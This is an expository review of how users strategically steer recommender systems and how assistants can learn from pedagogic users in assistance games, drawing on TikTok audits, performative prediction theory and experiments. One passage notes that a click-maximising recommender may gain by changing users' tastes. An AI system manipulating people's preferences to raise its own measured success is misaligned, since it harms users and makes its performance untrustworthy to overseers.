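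People also cannot keep up the effort of hiding their behaviour from a recommender system. One interviewee in *From Neglect to Resignation* said, "I can't control my dwell time and scrolling rhythm too". Users lose nothing by withholding a like, but they can hide their listening or viewing time only by giving up the song or video they wanted.

### Does steering work?

The music player experiment could not test this because its songs were random, and Cen and colleagues leave the question to future work. The most careful evidence comes from *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, in which Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) ran automated accounts on TikTok's mobile app and found a way to copy one account's viewing history onto others. They could then give several accounts the same history, have each behave differently and compare the feeds.

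The researchers first built up an account's interest in cooking by searching for it, watching 25 of the results, and then watching every cooking video in the account's feed and skipping the rest. Cooking made up 44.5% of the account's next 200 videos, compared with 8.5% for an account that skipped everything. In a separate test, cooking made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching it, 16% for accounts that skipped everything, and 4.75% for accounts that marked cooking videos "Not Interested". The last figure was statistically indistinguishable from the figure for an account with no interest in cooking.

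The button therefore works, at least when pressed by a machine that doesn't tire of doing so. Kaplan and colleagues compared it with skipping in 15 runs, five each for cooking, fitness and sports betting, and the button did significantly better in 10 of them. But users have to open the share menu or hold a finger on the video to find it, and many may not know it exists.

The researchers then had some accounts go back to watching the unwanted topic. They counted a relapse if an account was shown significantly more of the topic than one that kept rejecting it. Accounts that had only skipped relapsed in 11 of 15 runs, and accounts that had used the button relapsed in 5 of 15. Northeastern Global News (2026) quotes Kaplan as saying that the button is generally better than swiping, but that unwanted videos may still come to dominate the feed.

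Human users report less success. Some of Li's participants found that the button removed close matches but left somewhat related posts, and some had to press it several times. Fortune (2022) reports that a Mozilla audit with nearly 23,000 participants found YouTube's controls largely ineffective. The platforms and years differ, so these findings do not contradict the TikTok result. Kaplan and colleagues also note that a control can have a statistically significant effect and still fall short of what people expect. The accounts in their study rejected one topic every time and showed no new interest in its place, which few people would do.

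Users may also choose a less effective signal. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) found that watching a video had the strongest effect on later recommendations, followed by following an account. Likes helped only when they were given consistently to one kind of content. The participants in the music-player experiment gave more likes when they expected recommendations, and Cen and colleagues infer that they considered likes the most effective signal, though on TikTok it would have been one of the weaker ones. The TikTok audit used the website, which may treat likes differently than the app does, and its main conclusion is that such findings go out of date quickly.

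Steering can also do more than the user intended. One of Li's participants watched a long video to the end and then had to mark related posts "Not interested" several times to undo the effect. In a large field experiment, *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) found that a recommender can turn a temporary change in users' behaviour into a lasting change in engagement.

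None of this shows that people who steer end up with recommendations they like better. Kaplan and colleagues measured how much of a topic appeared in the feed, and a user who sees less cooking may still find the feed dull. Researchers could test this more directly by using the same copying method to build two accounts from a volunteer's history, one with the false likes and strategic skips left in and one with them removed. The volunteer would rate both feeds without knowing which is which. They would first have to identify their strategic actions, which the music-player experiment suggests people do imperfectly.

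Platforms have begun to let users say directly what they want to see, which might make some of these tactics unnecessary. Since October 2026, Facebook has let users describe their interests in their own words, but it combines these descriptions with the signals it already collects. Trattner (2026), in *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?*, asks what happens when an instruction conflicts with what the user does next.

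The TikTok audit partly answers this for a simpler instruction, the "Not Interested" button. Its accounts watched each unwanted video before pressing the button, and pressing it had more effect than watching. When accounts later watched without pressing it, the topic came back in a third of the runs. That would suit someone who has started to enjoy cooking videos again but not someone who is trying to stop betting, and TikTok may see the same behaviour from both.

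## What happens to a recommender system that learns from such users?

A platform keeps retraining its recommender system on recent clicks, which users made while looking at a feed that an earlier version chose. If users react to the feed, by steering it or just getting tired of it, each version of the system changes the data that the next version learns from.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. In their example, a bank that thinks a borrower may default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. When such effects shift the data, companies usually retrain their models. Perdomo and colleagues show that repeated retraining can reach a stable point, where the model is the best fit to the data it brings about, so retraining produces the same model again.

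### When retraining settles down

Suppose two music services each set the share of ballads in their feed, x, to the click rate that ballads had last month. The more ballads listeners get, the less often they click on one. The click rate is 0.6 − 0.5x on the first service and 0.88 − 1.2x on the second, where listeners react more strongly.

| Month | Share if the click rate is 0.6 − 0.5x | Share if the click rate is 0.88 − 1.2x |
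|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.544 |
| 4 | 0.375 | 0.227 |
| 5 | 0.413 | 0.607 |
| 6 | 0.394 | 0.151 |

*An invented example. Each share equals the click rate that the previous month's share produced.*

Both services would stay at a share of 0.4 if they reached it exactly, because that share produces a click rate of 0.4. The first service settles there. The second starts closer to 0.4, but its share swings further away each month until it reaches zero in month 10. If the service still shows its listeners a few ballads, their click rate is 0.88, so the next month's feed is almost all ballads, nobody clicks on them, and the share returns to zero.

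Whether the share settles depends on the slope of the click rate. Each retraining multiplies the share's distance from 0.4 by this slope, which is −0.5 on the first service and −1.2 on the second. Because the slope is negative, the share jumps from one side of 0.4 to the other. The distance shrinks if the slope is smaller than 1 in size, as on the first service, and grows if it is larger, as on the second. Naive users' clicks don't depend on the feed's overall mix, so their slope is zero and the share settles after a single retraining.

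Perdomo and colleagues prove a general version of this. They call the data ε-sensitive if a change in the model moves the data by at most ε times the size of that change. Retraining converges to a single stable point if ε is less than γ/β, where γ is the least curvature of the loss (the penalty for wrong predictions) and β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change. With squared error and a single number to predict, γ and β are equal, so retraining converges if ε is below 1. Here ε is the size of the click rate's slope. They also show that retraining may not converge if any one of their conditions fails.

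A stable point may not even exist. In another of their examples, the outcome is 1 whenever the prediction is below one half and 0 otherwise, so with repeated retraining the prediction alternates between 1 and 0 forever. A listener who plays every ballad until ballads fill half the feed, and then skips them all, would make the music service's recommendations alternate in the same way.

The second service could also retrain in smaller steps. If it moved the share only halfway towards the latest click rate each month, the share would go from 0.5 to 0.39 to 0.401 and settle at 0.4. This works because its listeners click less when they are shown more. If more exposure made them click so much more that the slope was above +1, smaller steps would only slow the drift away from the stable point.

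A stable point may not be the best one, even by the system's own measure. On the first service, the average squared error is slightly lower at a share of 0.425 than at the stable share of 0.4. The prediction is a little off at 0.425, but the extra ballads make clicks rarer and individual listeners easier to predict. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the two points are close together when the model has little influence on the data. The service can't infer from either point how many ballads its listeners want.

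The evidence for all this consists of mathematical results and a simulation of loan applicants who adapt to a bank's scoring model. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) reviews later work that extends the convergence results to several systems retraining at once, users who lose trust after bad predictions, and generative models trained on their own output. All of these results require some limit on how strongly the data respond to the model.

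### Who gains when users steer?

Perdomo and colleagues' approach doesn't require knowing why users react. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025), a survey, contrasts it with models that start from what users want. Researchers can also use the second kind of model to work out who gains from steering and who loses.

In the 2023 model by Cen and colleagues, steering can benefit both the user and the platform. Their example is a video platform that sorts viewers into only three types: those who click only on horror, those who click only on comedy, and those who click on anything. Suppose a viewer enjoys 80% of the horror films and 10% of the comedies. If they click on everything they enjoy, the platform classifies them as someone who clicks on anything and shows them equal amounts of each, so they enjoy 45% of their feed. If they ignore every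 comedy, including those they would enjoy, the platform shows them horror 99% of the time and they enjoy about 79%. The platform also gains, because it earns money from clicks.

The platform can no longer rely on these data when it considers changing its algorithm. Suppose it wants to show fewer toxic videos, and many of this viewer's favourite horror films count as toxic. It has no record of the viewer clicking on a comedy, so it predicts that the change will reduce clicks. But the viewer might respond by clicking only on comedies, and Cen and colleagues construct a case in which the platform would get more clicks than before. They also prove that such a prediction can be almost as wrong as the range of possible payoffs allows, even if the new algorithm barely differs from the old one and the platform's user models are flexible enough to describe any behaviour. If users are naive, a platform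 with equally flexible models can make the prediction as accurate as it likes.

This is a worst-case result. Cen and colleagues show that, for any platform, some user and some change of algorithm would make the prediction fail, but they don't show how often this happens in practice. They also assume that users know exactly how the algorithm works, though they expect users who misunderstand it to make the problem worse.

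Cen and colleagues prove that adding more types of user to the model can leave the platform worse off. The horror fan benefits from being misclassified. If the platform adds a fourth type that matches their selective clicking more closely but leads to a worse feed, they must distort their behaviour further to avoid being assigned to it.

*Recommending to Strategic Users* (Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata, 2023) models a video platform where the effects of steering differ between groups. The platform first shows new users a mixture of videos, then bases its recommendations on what they watched, assuming that they watch what they like. In the main example, a majority and a minority both enjoy mainstream videos, but each group also has its own favourites. Majority users watch what they like, while minority users watch every minority video, including those they dislike, and skip mainstream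 videos they would enjoy, so their behaviour fits the stereotype of their group more closely than their tastes do.

The example does not fully support this, because its two distortions do not occur together. The platform recommends minority videos to any user who has watched only minority videos or nothing at all, so someone who skips everything mainstream gains nothing by watching minority videos they dislike. Skipping mainstream videos helps only if the minority makes up at least about 42% of users. (The printed formula for the minority's size gives more than half, apparently because a sign is reversed.) If the minority is smaller, the platform assumes that a user with an empty record belongs to the majority. Minority users may then gain by watching extra minority videos, but not by skipping mainstream ones.

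Haupt and colleagues also prove a more general result for populations with two types of user. When members of a group exaggerate, each would do at least as well if the others stopped. The platform learns to associate the group with extreme behaviour, so it is less likely to recognise a member who watches normally.

There is some evidence that people use gender stereotypes to steer recommender systems. Haupt and colleagues asked 100 American TikTok users which videos they would watch to get less make-up content. Most chose American football in one scenario and weightlifting in another. When participants explained their choices in these and two similar scenarios, more than half relied on ideas about what men and women watch. The scenarios were hypothetical and offered only a few options, so they are better evidence of how people think steering works than of what people do.

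### Users who steer together

In both of these models, the user wants a better feed for themselves. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* considers people who click to change what others see, such as TikTok users who deliberately engage with books by marginalised authors because they think the algorithm suppresses these authors. This can work because many recommenders use data about similar users to fill gaps in their data about one user.

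In the paper's model, the platform arranges everyone's ratings in a table and keeps only the strongest patterns. A pattern's strength is its singular value, a standard measure of how much of the table it accounts for. Suppose nine readers rate a crime novel 1 and a poetry book 0, and a tenth does the reverse. The crime pattern then has a strength of 3 and the poetry pattern has a strength of 1. If the platform drops every pattern weaker than 1.4, it loses the tenth reader's preference for poetry and recommends the crime novel to everyone.

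If four crime readers rate the poetry book 0.9 to help it, the weaker pattern rises to about 1.52, so the platform keeps it and recommends poetry to the tenth reader. The four helpers still get crime, which they rated higher. But if all nine crime readers join in, the weaker pattern falls to 0.73, because the table now looks as if almost everybody likes both books, and the tenth reader gets the crime novel again. Such a campaign can therefore fail with too many helpers as well as too few.

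The paper also simulates a campaign with data from Goodreads, a site where readers keep lists of books. The researchers trained a language model on the records of 85,238 users to recommend young-adult books. They then retrained it on altered records in which 80% of the readers of the most popular books had each added one of ten little-known books. Before the retraining, the model recommended each little-known book to between 7% and 58% of the test readers who had actually chosen it. Afterwards, it recommended each one to at least 90% of those readers, and its overall accuracy fell by no more than 0.2%. However, only 10 to 26 test readers had chosen each book, and few real campaigns could recruit 80% of the readers of bestsellers.

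According to the paper, a campaign against the algorithm can also benefit the platform. In one version of this result, the platform benefits from accurate recommendations, so it gains when the tenth reader gets poetry. In the other, it benefits from engagement, defined as the sum of all ratings. Extra ratings raise that sum by definition, so the second version is weak evidence about real platforms, which may lose money if people spend time on things they don't enjoy.

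Attempts to influence other people's feeds are fairly common. In the paper's May 2025 survey of 100 Americans, 32 said they had interacted with something, or avoided doing so, to change what others would see. Of the 20 who had interacted for this reason, 16 wanted to promote creators or sources they liked or supported. Of the 20 who had avoided interacting, 8 wanted to stop content they considered harmful from spreading. More people had tried to influence their own feeds: 68 had interacted with something to see more like it. A platform that treats every click as a sign of the user's own taste will misread users who click to change what others see.

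### When tastes change too

In all three models, users' tastes stay the same, but the feed may also change what people like. Suppose the music service raises the share of ballads from 20% to 60%, and one listener's click rate falls from 50% to 30%. The listener may like ballads as much as ever and be clicking less so that the service plays fewer of them, or the extra ballads may have made them like ballads less. The click record is the same in both cases, so the service can't determine from it which is true.

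Perdomo and colleagues' basic framework assumes that the same model always produces the same data, and therefore that the clicks would return if the share went back to 20%. A lasting change of taste breaks this assumption. But going back to 20% is not a conclusive test, since a listener who was merely tired of ballads may recover, and one who was steering may carry on out of habit. The service would also need to ask listeners what they like, or observe what they choose when they know that no system will learn from it.

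Exposure can also make people like something more. Suppose a listener's click rate is 0.2 + 0.5x. The stable point is again 0.4, where the service's prediction is exactly right. But this listener would have clicked on only 20% of ballads if the feed had contained hardly any, so the service caused half of the liking it measures. As Franklin (2022) describes, if a system influences its users' preferences, nobody can tell whether it does well because it serves them or because it has changed them to suit it. Measuring accuracy after retraining doesn't help, because the service is equally accurate in both cases. The problem is worse for a system trained to maximise clicks, which may gain by changing tastes, as *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* warned.

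Steering and changes of taste can also occur together. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models people whose opinions drift as they consume recommended content, and who choose whether to consume it so as to limit that drift. Such a person may skip a video they would enjoy because they don't want their taste to shift further toward such videos. The skip is then evidence about the taste they want to have, which may differ from their current taste.

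### How many users are strategic?

Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz (2023), in *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems*, think strategic behaviour by users, such as steering, is likely to be limited, if it exists at all. They expect most users to pick whatever they like best at the moment, perhaps with some random noise, but they don't measure this. They worry more about creators and sellers.

Part of the disagreement is about what "strategic" means. Boutilier and colleagues reserve the word for people who anticipate how other agents will act or react. By that definition, someone who plays a track they don't much like to get more by the same artist may only be planning, if they believe the system is trying to help them. Cen and colleagues would call that person strategic. Either way, the play misleads a system that treats it as a sign that the person likes the track. Someone who hides their taste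 because they think the platform is pushing its own content would count as strategic under both definitions.

The surveys show that many people have steered at some point. In the survey by Haupt and colleagues, about 60% said they did something to shape their TikTok feed. But someone who steers once a month may still click naively the rest of the time, so Boutilier and colleagues could be right about most clicks.

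In the invented music example, suppose only a quarter of listeners react as strongly as those on the second service, and the rest click on 40% of ballads whatever the ballad share x. The overall click rate is then 0.52 − 0.3x, and retraining quickly settles at a ballad share of 0.4. A few strategic users therefore do little harm if everybody gets the same feed. But a personalised service learns from each listener separately, so the naive majority's clicks cannot stabilise the feed of somebody who reacts strongly.

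### What can a platform do?

A platform can give users explicit controls, such as likes, follows and "see less" buttons. Haupt and colleagues argue that these are easier to interpret than viewing, because people can use them without giving up a video they want to watch. They conclude that a platform can take such feedback at face value. The music-player experiment by Cen and colleagues is evidence against this, since participants pressed "like" far more often when they thought likes counted. Users report their taste through likes, and may misreport it to get a better feed. An instruction such as "show me less of this" is safer, because users who want less of something can say so directly. Kaplan and colleagues found some evidence that these instructions work, at least for the automated TikTok accounts they tested.

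Cen and colleagues also recommend letting users choose between several algorithms, such as a personalised feed and a chronological one. Someone who wants serious videos on some days and junk on others could then switch feeds instead of keeping two accounts. Boutilier and colleagues expect users to trust a system more, and have less incentive to manipulate it, if they can tell it their preferences and it explains its recommendations. Both proposals are plausible, but these papers argue for them from theory and do not test them on users.

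Before changing anything, a platform could test whether behaviour depends on the algorithm, for example by giving randomly chosen groups different shares of ballads and comparing their click rates. On the first music service, shares of 0.3 and 0.5 would produce click rates of 0.45 and 0.35. From the slope of −0.5, the service could conclude that retraining will settle. This test would not show why people react. To detect steering, the platform has to change only what users believe about the algorithm, as the music-player experiment did in a laboratory. On a real service, the platform would have to tell some users something new and true about how it learns, and they might tell the others.

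If the test finds steering, the platform may be tempted to switch to a signal that users don't know about, such as how long they pause on each post. Cen and colleagues warn that users will find out, start to steer that signal too, and trust the platform less. The warning about steering may be too strong, since people find it hard to control how long they look at something, but the loss of trust does not depend on whether they succeed.

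Cen and colleagues prefer to remove users' reason to steer. They call a platform trustworthy if users cannot do better in the long run by steering, and if a naive user receives at least a minimum benefit. The second condition is necessary because a platform that recommended only videos everyone hated would meet the first.

Haupt and colleagues suggest an automatic incognito mode, in which the platform announces that watching certain videos will not affect later recommendations. If it did this for mainstream videos, minority users could watch them without fear that the platform would stop recommending their favourites. But the platform would also learn less about its users, which makes later recommendations to the minority worse in the main example. Two other proposals have similar drawbacks. Giving more weight to minority tastes leads to more mistakes for the majority, and showing new users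 more revealing videos may mean showing them videos they enjoy less.

The evidence that people would behave differently comes from the same TikTok survey, in which 28 of the 100 participants said that if the app had a private mode, they would watch things they currently avoid, things they don't want filling their feed, or a wider range of videos. Another 14 said they would change nothing because they would lose personalisation. These are predictions about a mode that users would switch on themselves. If the mode were automatic, users would also have to believe that the platform was ignoring what they watched, and those who doubted it would keep steering their feeds.

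## Does it help when the user acts in order to be understood?

Most people who steer a recommender can only guess how it will interpret their actions, and many of their tactics mislead it. In an assistance game, the user and the assistant share one goal, so the user benefits when the assistant learns that goal quickly. A pedagogic user picks actions partly to make the goal easy to infer, even if that means doing the task slightly worse at first.

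Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that acting in order to be understood can help, using an example about office supplies. The user values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The assistant initially considers every value of θ equally likely. The user first makes two items in any mix. The assistant watches, then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

An expert working alone would make two staples if θ is below 0.5, two paperclips if it is above, and one of each only if it is exactly 0.5. An assistant that expects an expert therefore takes two staples to mean that θ is between 0 and 0.5, and makes 90 staples. If θ is 0.49, the user's two staples are worth 1.02 and the assistant's 90 are worth 45.9, for a total of 46.92. If the user makes one of each instead, they lose 0.02 on their own turn, but the assistant concludes that θ is 0.5 and makes 50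 of each, which brings the total to 51. By the same calculation, making one of each is better for every θ between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.446 to 0.554.

The user has told the assistant something slightly false, since θ is not 0.5. This does no harm here, because an assistant that knew θ exactly would make 50 of each for any value between 0.444 and 0.556, which is almost the same range.

The proof is this one counterexample, so it shows only that expert demonstration is sometimes a poor way to teach. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a user who steers a robot around a map and then leaves it to act alone. The expert demonstration goes straight to the most valuable spot and stays there, so the robot learns where that spot is and little else. An instructive demonstration also visits the second-best spot. Across 500 randomly drawn goals, the instructive demonstrations left the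 robot with a better estimate of the goal and smaller losses. The simulated user had a large advantage over a real one, because it had access to the robot's learning algorithm.

### Showing and doing

People change how they do a task when they want somebody to learn from it. In *Showing versus Doing*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) had 60 online workers move through a grid to one of three goals. The "doing" group earned a bonus for reaching the goal. The "showing" group earned a bonus that depended on how well a partner did after seeing their moves without knowing the goal. One goal was up and to the right, and going right first looked like heading for a different goal, while going up first did not. For the two goals where the route mattered, the showing group took the clearer route on an average of 1.82 of 3 trials, compared with 1.05 for the doing group. The showing group did this even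 though reaching the goal revealed it anyway.

In the second experiment, orange, purple and cyan tiles could each be safe or lose the player 2 points, and the partner had to learn which colours were safe. An efficient path to the finish gives little information about tiles it doesn't touch. People who were showing the partner which colours were safe wandered across several of them, stayed on coloured tiles when plain white ones were available, and went back and forth over the boundaries between colours. They returned to a square they had already visited 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times for people who were just doing the task. Both groups won as many points, but the game had no penalty for extra steps, whereas somebody teaching a robot to clean a kitchen would lose time on every detour.

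The detours helped even a learning algorithm that was not designed to account for them. When Ho and colleagues ran a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm on both sets of paths, it recovered the tile values better from the paths of people who were showing.

Human learners can do more because they can take into account that somebody is teaching them. In *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2018) showed new participants the 464 recorded paths from the tile experiment and asked them to judge whether each colour was safe. Half read that the demonstrator knew they were watching and was trying to show them the colours. Most of the benefit came from how the demonstrator acted. Watching a path made for teaching multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 1.5, while believing that it was made for teaching multiplied them by about 1.14,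 an effect that was only just significant.

In all of these experiments, researchers asked people to teach other people. Kumar and Steyvers (2023), in *Help me help you*, also studied pairs of people, but their instructions asked the pairs to share the work and did not mention teaching. They analysed 80 pairs playing an assistance game with coloured blocks in three rooms. One player had a secret goal, such as getting all the blue blocks into room C, and the other could either move a block to help or pass.

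In one position, two moves bring the player one step closer to the same goal, but moving a blue block straight to room C fits six of the game's 48 goals, while lifting a green block off a blue one fits twelve. The players' useful first moves ruled out significantly more goals than random useful moves did. The players may have been teaching the helpers, but carrying a blue block to the blue blocks' destination is also the first move that comes to mind. The helpers were cautious and skipped more than 40% of their first turns.

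### The ladder

If users act in order to teach, an assistant can do better by interpreting their actions as teaching. Linguists call this kind of interpretation pragmatic. *Communication in Action* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a friend who says they ate some of the pizza in the refrigerator. That would be true even if they had eaten all of it, but listeners assume some is left, because a friend who had finished it would have said so.

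The user and the assistant can reason about each other at several levels. A naive user does the task as if nobody were watching. A literal assistant assumes the user is naive and infers the goal on that basis, as ordinary inverse reinforcement learning does. A pedagogic user predicts what the literal assistant will infer and picks the action that will lead to the best result once the assistant has responded. A pragmatic assistant assumes the user is pedagogic. The levels could continue indefinitely, next with a user who predicts what the pragmatic assistant will infer, but models of this kind usually need only a few levels to predict what people do.

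In *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017) look for a user policy and an assistant policy that fit each other, instead of using rungs. The user follows the Boltzmann model again, but the value of an action now includes everything the assistant will do after learning from that action. What the assistant learns depends on the user's policy, so the two policies have to be solved together. There may be several solutions. For example, a user could press a blue button to ask for a blue object or a red one, and either convention works if both parties follow it.

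In this model, the user cares about the meal or the paperclips and teaches the assistant only as far as that improves the result. In the 2018 model by Ho and colleagues, the demonstrator instead gets a separate reward for each increase in the observer's belief in the truth. The second assumption seems a better fit for the people who refused unfair offers in order to train an AI that nobody would ever meet.

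Fisac and colleagues tested their solution in a simulated kitchen. In one run, the user wants soup, but the robot initially believes they want salad. At the second turn, the user waits. A pedagogic user who wanted salad would have added spinach, so the pragmatic robot infers that the user wants soup. A literal robot that sees the same actions never makes that inference.

With four recipes and a fairly reliable user (β = 5), the pedagogic user and pragmatic robot cooked the right dish 97% of the time, compared with 46% for a naive user and literal robot. When the user's choices were very noisy (β = 1), each action revealed less about which dish they wanted, and the figures fell to 29% and 24%.

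That comparison changes the user and the robot together. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) varied them separately, again in a simulated kitchen with four recipes. Averaged over four kinds of robot, a perfectly rational user got the right dish 94% of the time when they taught and 70% when they did not, and a noisy user 91% and 41%. The choice of robot mattered much less. Averaged over the four kinds of user, both pragmatic robots scored about 77%. A literal robot scored 76% if it assumed users were perfectly rational and 66% if it assumed they were noisy. Most of the gain came from the user's teaching, as in the 2018 experiment with human observers.

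Malik and colleagues also ran a small pilot study, which they call very preliminary. Twelve people cooked with two virtual robots, a pragmatic one described to them as a "student" and a literal one described as an "observer". Overall the pragmatic robot did only marginally better (p = 0.08). It was clearly better with five possible recipes, but no better with two, three or four. Each person tried each number of recipes once per robot, so the result for five recipes rests on 24 attempts. Ten of the twelve preferred the pragmatic robot, though the "student" label may have helped. Many participants said they behaved the same way with both robots, which is perhaps the most useful finding. One said that with either robot she picked ingredients to rule out the wrong recipes as fast as possible.

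### When the user cannot get through

A literal assistant with a good teacher has done rather well so far, but Lazarski and Fernández Fisac give an example in which the outcome depends entirely on the assistant's level of reasoning about the user.

A user and a robot are building one of two shapes out of four blocks. Two blocks are already stacked. Shape A needs two more at the side. Shape B, an L, needs one at the side and one on top. The user places the third block and the robot places the fourth. The user doesn't care which way the shape faces, so the only choice is whether to put the third block at the side or on top.

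A block at the side is the only good move for somebody who wants A. For somebody who wants the L it is one of two equally good moves, so a perfectly rational naive user who wants the L picks it half the time. If b is the robot's prior for A, then after seeing a side block a literal robot's belief in A is

b / (b + ½(1 − b)) = 2b / (1 + b)

This is the highest belief that any assumption about the user's rationality can produce, because the calculation already assumes perfect rationality and any noise in the choice lowers the belief.

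When b = 0.3, the ceiling is 0.6/1.3, or about 0.46, so the robot still gives the L a higher probability and puts the last block on top, which makes an L. If the user puts the third block on top instead, the robot becomes certain of the L and adds the side block, which also makes an L. A user who wants A therefore cannot get it, however well they understand the robot. The same is true whenever b is below 1/3, the point at which 2b/(1 + b) equals one half.

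The ceiling depends on how many good moves each goal allows. If the true goal has k good moves, and the rival goal has m, including all k of those, the ceiling is mb / (mb + k(1 − b)). When the two goals have the same good moves, the robot learns nothing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had found a similar problem in their map simulations. Their robot learned less when it assumed nearly perfect behaviour than when it assumed some noise, because under the first assumption many different goals led to the same best path, and the teacher could not show which one was meant.

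Suppose a pedagogic user anticipates how the literal robot will respond, and the robot makes occasional mistakes because it chooses by the Boltzmann model with β = 1. Each correct block is worth 1 and each wrong one −1. After a side block, the robot is nearly undecided about what the user wants, so it puts the last block on top with a probability of only 0.54. After a top block, it is certain the user wants the L and puts the last block at the side with a probability of 0.88. A user who wants the L therefore does better to start on top, while one who wants A does better to start at the side, which gives them a 0.46 chance of getting it instead of none.

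A pragmatic robot that expects these choices can take a side block to mean A. If it assumes a perfectly rational user, one side block raises its belief in A to 1 from any starting point above zero, and it completes the shape. If it allows for a noisy user, with β = 2 as in the skipped-song example, one side block still raises its belief from 0.30 to about 0.66.

| Rung | Expects | What happens when the prior for A is 0.3 |
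|---|---|---|
| Naive user | nobody | Starts at the side for A, and at the side or on top for the L |
| Literal assistant | a naive user | After a side block, believes in A at 0.46 and builds the L |
| Pedagogic user | a literal assistant | Starts at the side for A and on top for the L |
| Pragmatic assistant | a pedagogic user | After a side block, is sure of A and builds it |

*The ladder in the block-building example, with perfectly rational users.*

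The same reasoning applies here as in the pizza example. A block on top could only mean the L, so a user who doesn't put one there probably means the other option, just as a speaker who doesn't say "all" probably means less than all.

This argument depends on the literal robot in the user's imagination making mistakes, though. If it never did, a user who wanted the L would get it whichever move they made, and would have no reason to prefer the top. When b is below 1/3, the user's preference for the top shrinks exponentially as the imagined robot becomes more reliable. With a prior of 0.01 and a β of 5 for that robot, the user gets their L 99.993% of the time after a side block and 99.995% after a top block. A perfectly rational user would act on any difference, however small, as Lazarski and Fernández Fisac point out, but a person would not notice this one. The designer can make the imagined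 robot more error-prone by setting β to 1, as in most of the paper's calculations, but that does not make real users reason about it. They would have to find the code natural for some other reason, perhaps because starting on top is the obvious way to say "L".

### When one round is enough

Solving an assistance game exactly is normally out of reach, because the assistant has to plan over everything it might come to believe. Malik and colleagues found a much faster method, which solved a kitchen with six recipes in 0.3 seconds where the older one ran out of memory at four. Even so, it still plans over beliefs, and that remains too slow for larger tasks. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac ask when climbing the ladder once, from the naive user to the pragmatic assistant, gives the exact answer. They prove that it does under two conditions:

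- Every goal has at least one move that is best for a pedagogic user with that goal, and none of these moves is also best for a user with a different goal.
- Signalling is free. After any of these moves, the pair can still do as well as if the assistant had known the goal from the beginning.

If both conditions hold, the assistant knows the goal after one move, and the pair does as well as if it had known the goal from the start. No pair of policies can do better than a fully informed team, so theirs is optimal for the whole game, not only for the next step. The result applies in the limit where both parties are perfectly rational. The conditions are quick to check, because the time needed grows only with the number of goals times the number of moves open to the user times the number open to the assistant.

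The blocks meet both conditions, since a side block and a top block make the same L in either order. Unlike in the model by Fisac and colleagues, the user doesn't have to work out what the robot currently believes, because the best signal for each shape is the same whatever the robot's prior.

The office supplies example meets neither condition. Its three possible moves cannot give every value of θ its own signal, and the user with θ = 0.49 gives up 0.02 to signal their goal. In any game, the first condition requires at least as many moves as goals. It also fails if one move is the best signal for two goals, a case that Lazarski and Fernández Fisac leave to later work. Many everyday requests probably have too few moves, because a person might want far more things than they could hint at in a single step.

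The paper's tests are all calculations with a simulated user, for the two shapes, over a range of priors and levels of rationality. The grid experiments by Ho and colleagues give some reason to think that people trying to show a robot what they want would start the L on top, since participants preferred the unmistakable route even when they did not need it. But someone who just wants an L and isn't thinking about the robot has no reason to avoid starting at the side. About half of such users would start there, and at a prior of 0.3 the pragmatic robot would then build shape A, while the literal robot would build the L.

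## What goes wrong when the assistant misjudges why the user is acting?

A pragmatic robot assumes the user is trying to teach it, so it can see a signal where the user intended none, while a literal robot doesn't make this assumption and can miss a signal the user did intend. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, ask which robot is safer when the designer doesn't know whether the user will be teaching.

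In their example, a robot is allowed on the pavement and has to learn from one demonstration whether it is also allowed on the grass. If it is, a naive user takes either route half the time, while a pedagogic user always crosses the grass to show the robot that it can. Suppose the grass is allowed but a naive user takes the pavement. A pragmatic robot concludes that the grass is off limits, because a pedagogic user would have crossed it if that were allowed. A literal robot that started from even odds raises the probability that the grass is off limits only to two thirds.

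### Four pairings

Milli and Dragan prove a ranking of the four possible pairings, from best to worst, with ties possible:

1. pragmatic assistant, pedagogic user
2. literal assistant, pedagogic user
3. literal assistant, naive user
4. pragmatic assistant, naive user

The proof has three steps. The pragmatic assistant is the best response to a pedagogic user, so a pedagogic user does at least as well with it as with a literal assistant. With a literal assistant, a pedagogic user does at least as well as a naive user, by the paper's definition of "pedagogic". The literal assistant is the best response to a naive user, so a naive user does at least as well with it as with a pragmatic assistant. The proof holds for any game in which both parties receive the same payoff, even if the user is not perfectly rational.

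The assistant is wrong about the user in two of the pairings, and the literal assistant's mistake is never worse than the other assistant's. Milli and Dragan therefore consider the literal assistant more robust.

They then tested both robots on the paths that 60 people had made in the coloured-tile experiment by Ho and colleagues. Each robot had to guess from each path which of eight combinations of safe and dangerous colours was the true one. As the ranking predicts, the pragmatic robot did significantly worse with people who were just doing the task than the literal robot did with people who were teaching. The literal robot also did slightly better than the pragmatic one with people who were teaching, but the difference was not significant. The pragmatic robot had done better with simulated teachers, so real teachers must differ from the simulated ones.

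One difference between the real teachers and the model is that some of the teachers barely taught. The naive model better described 89.7% of the people who were just doing the task, but the pedagogic model better described only 70.0% of those who were asked to teach. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group in which 70% taught and the rest did not, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell by ten percentage points to 90%, which was still higher than the literal robot's nearly unchanged accuracy. The real teachers must also have departed from the model in other ways, which Milli and Dragan could not identify.

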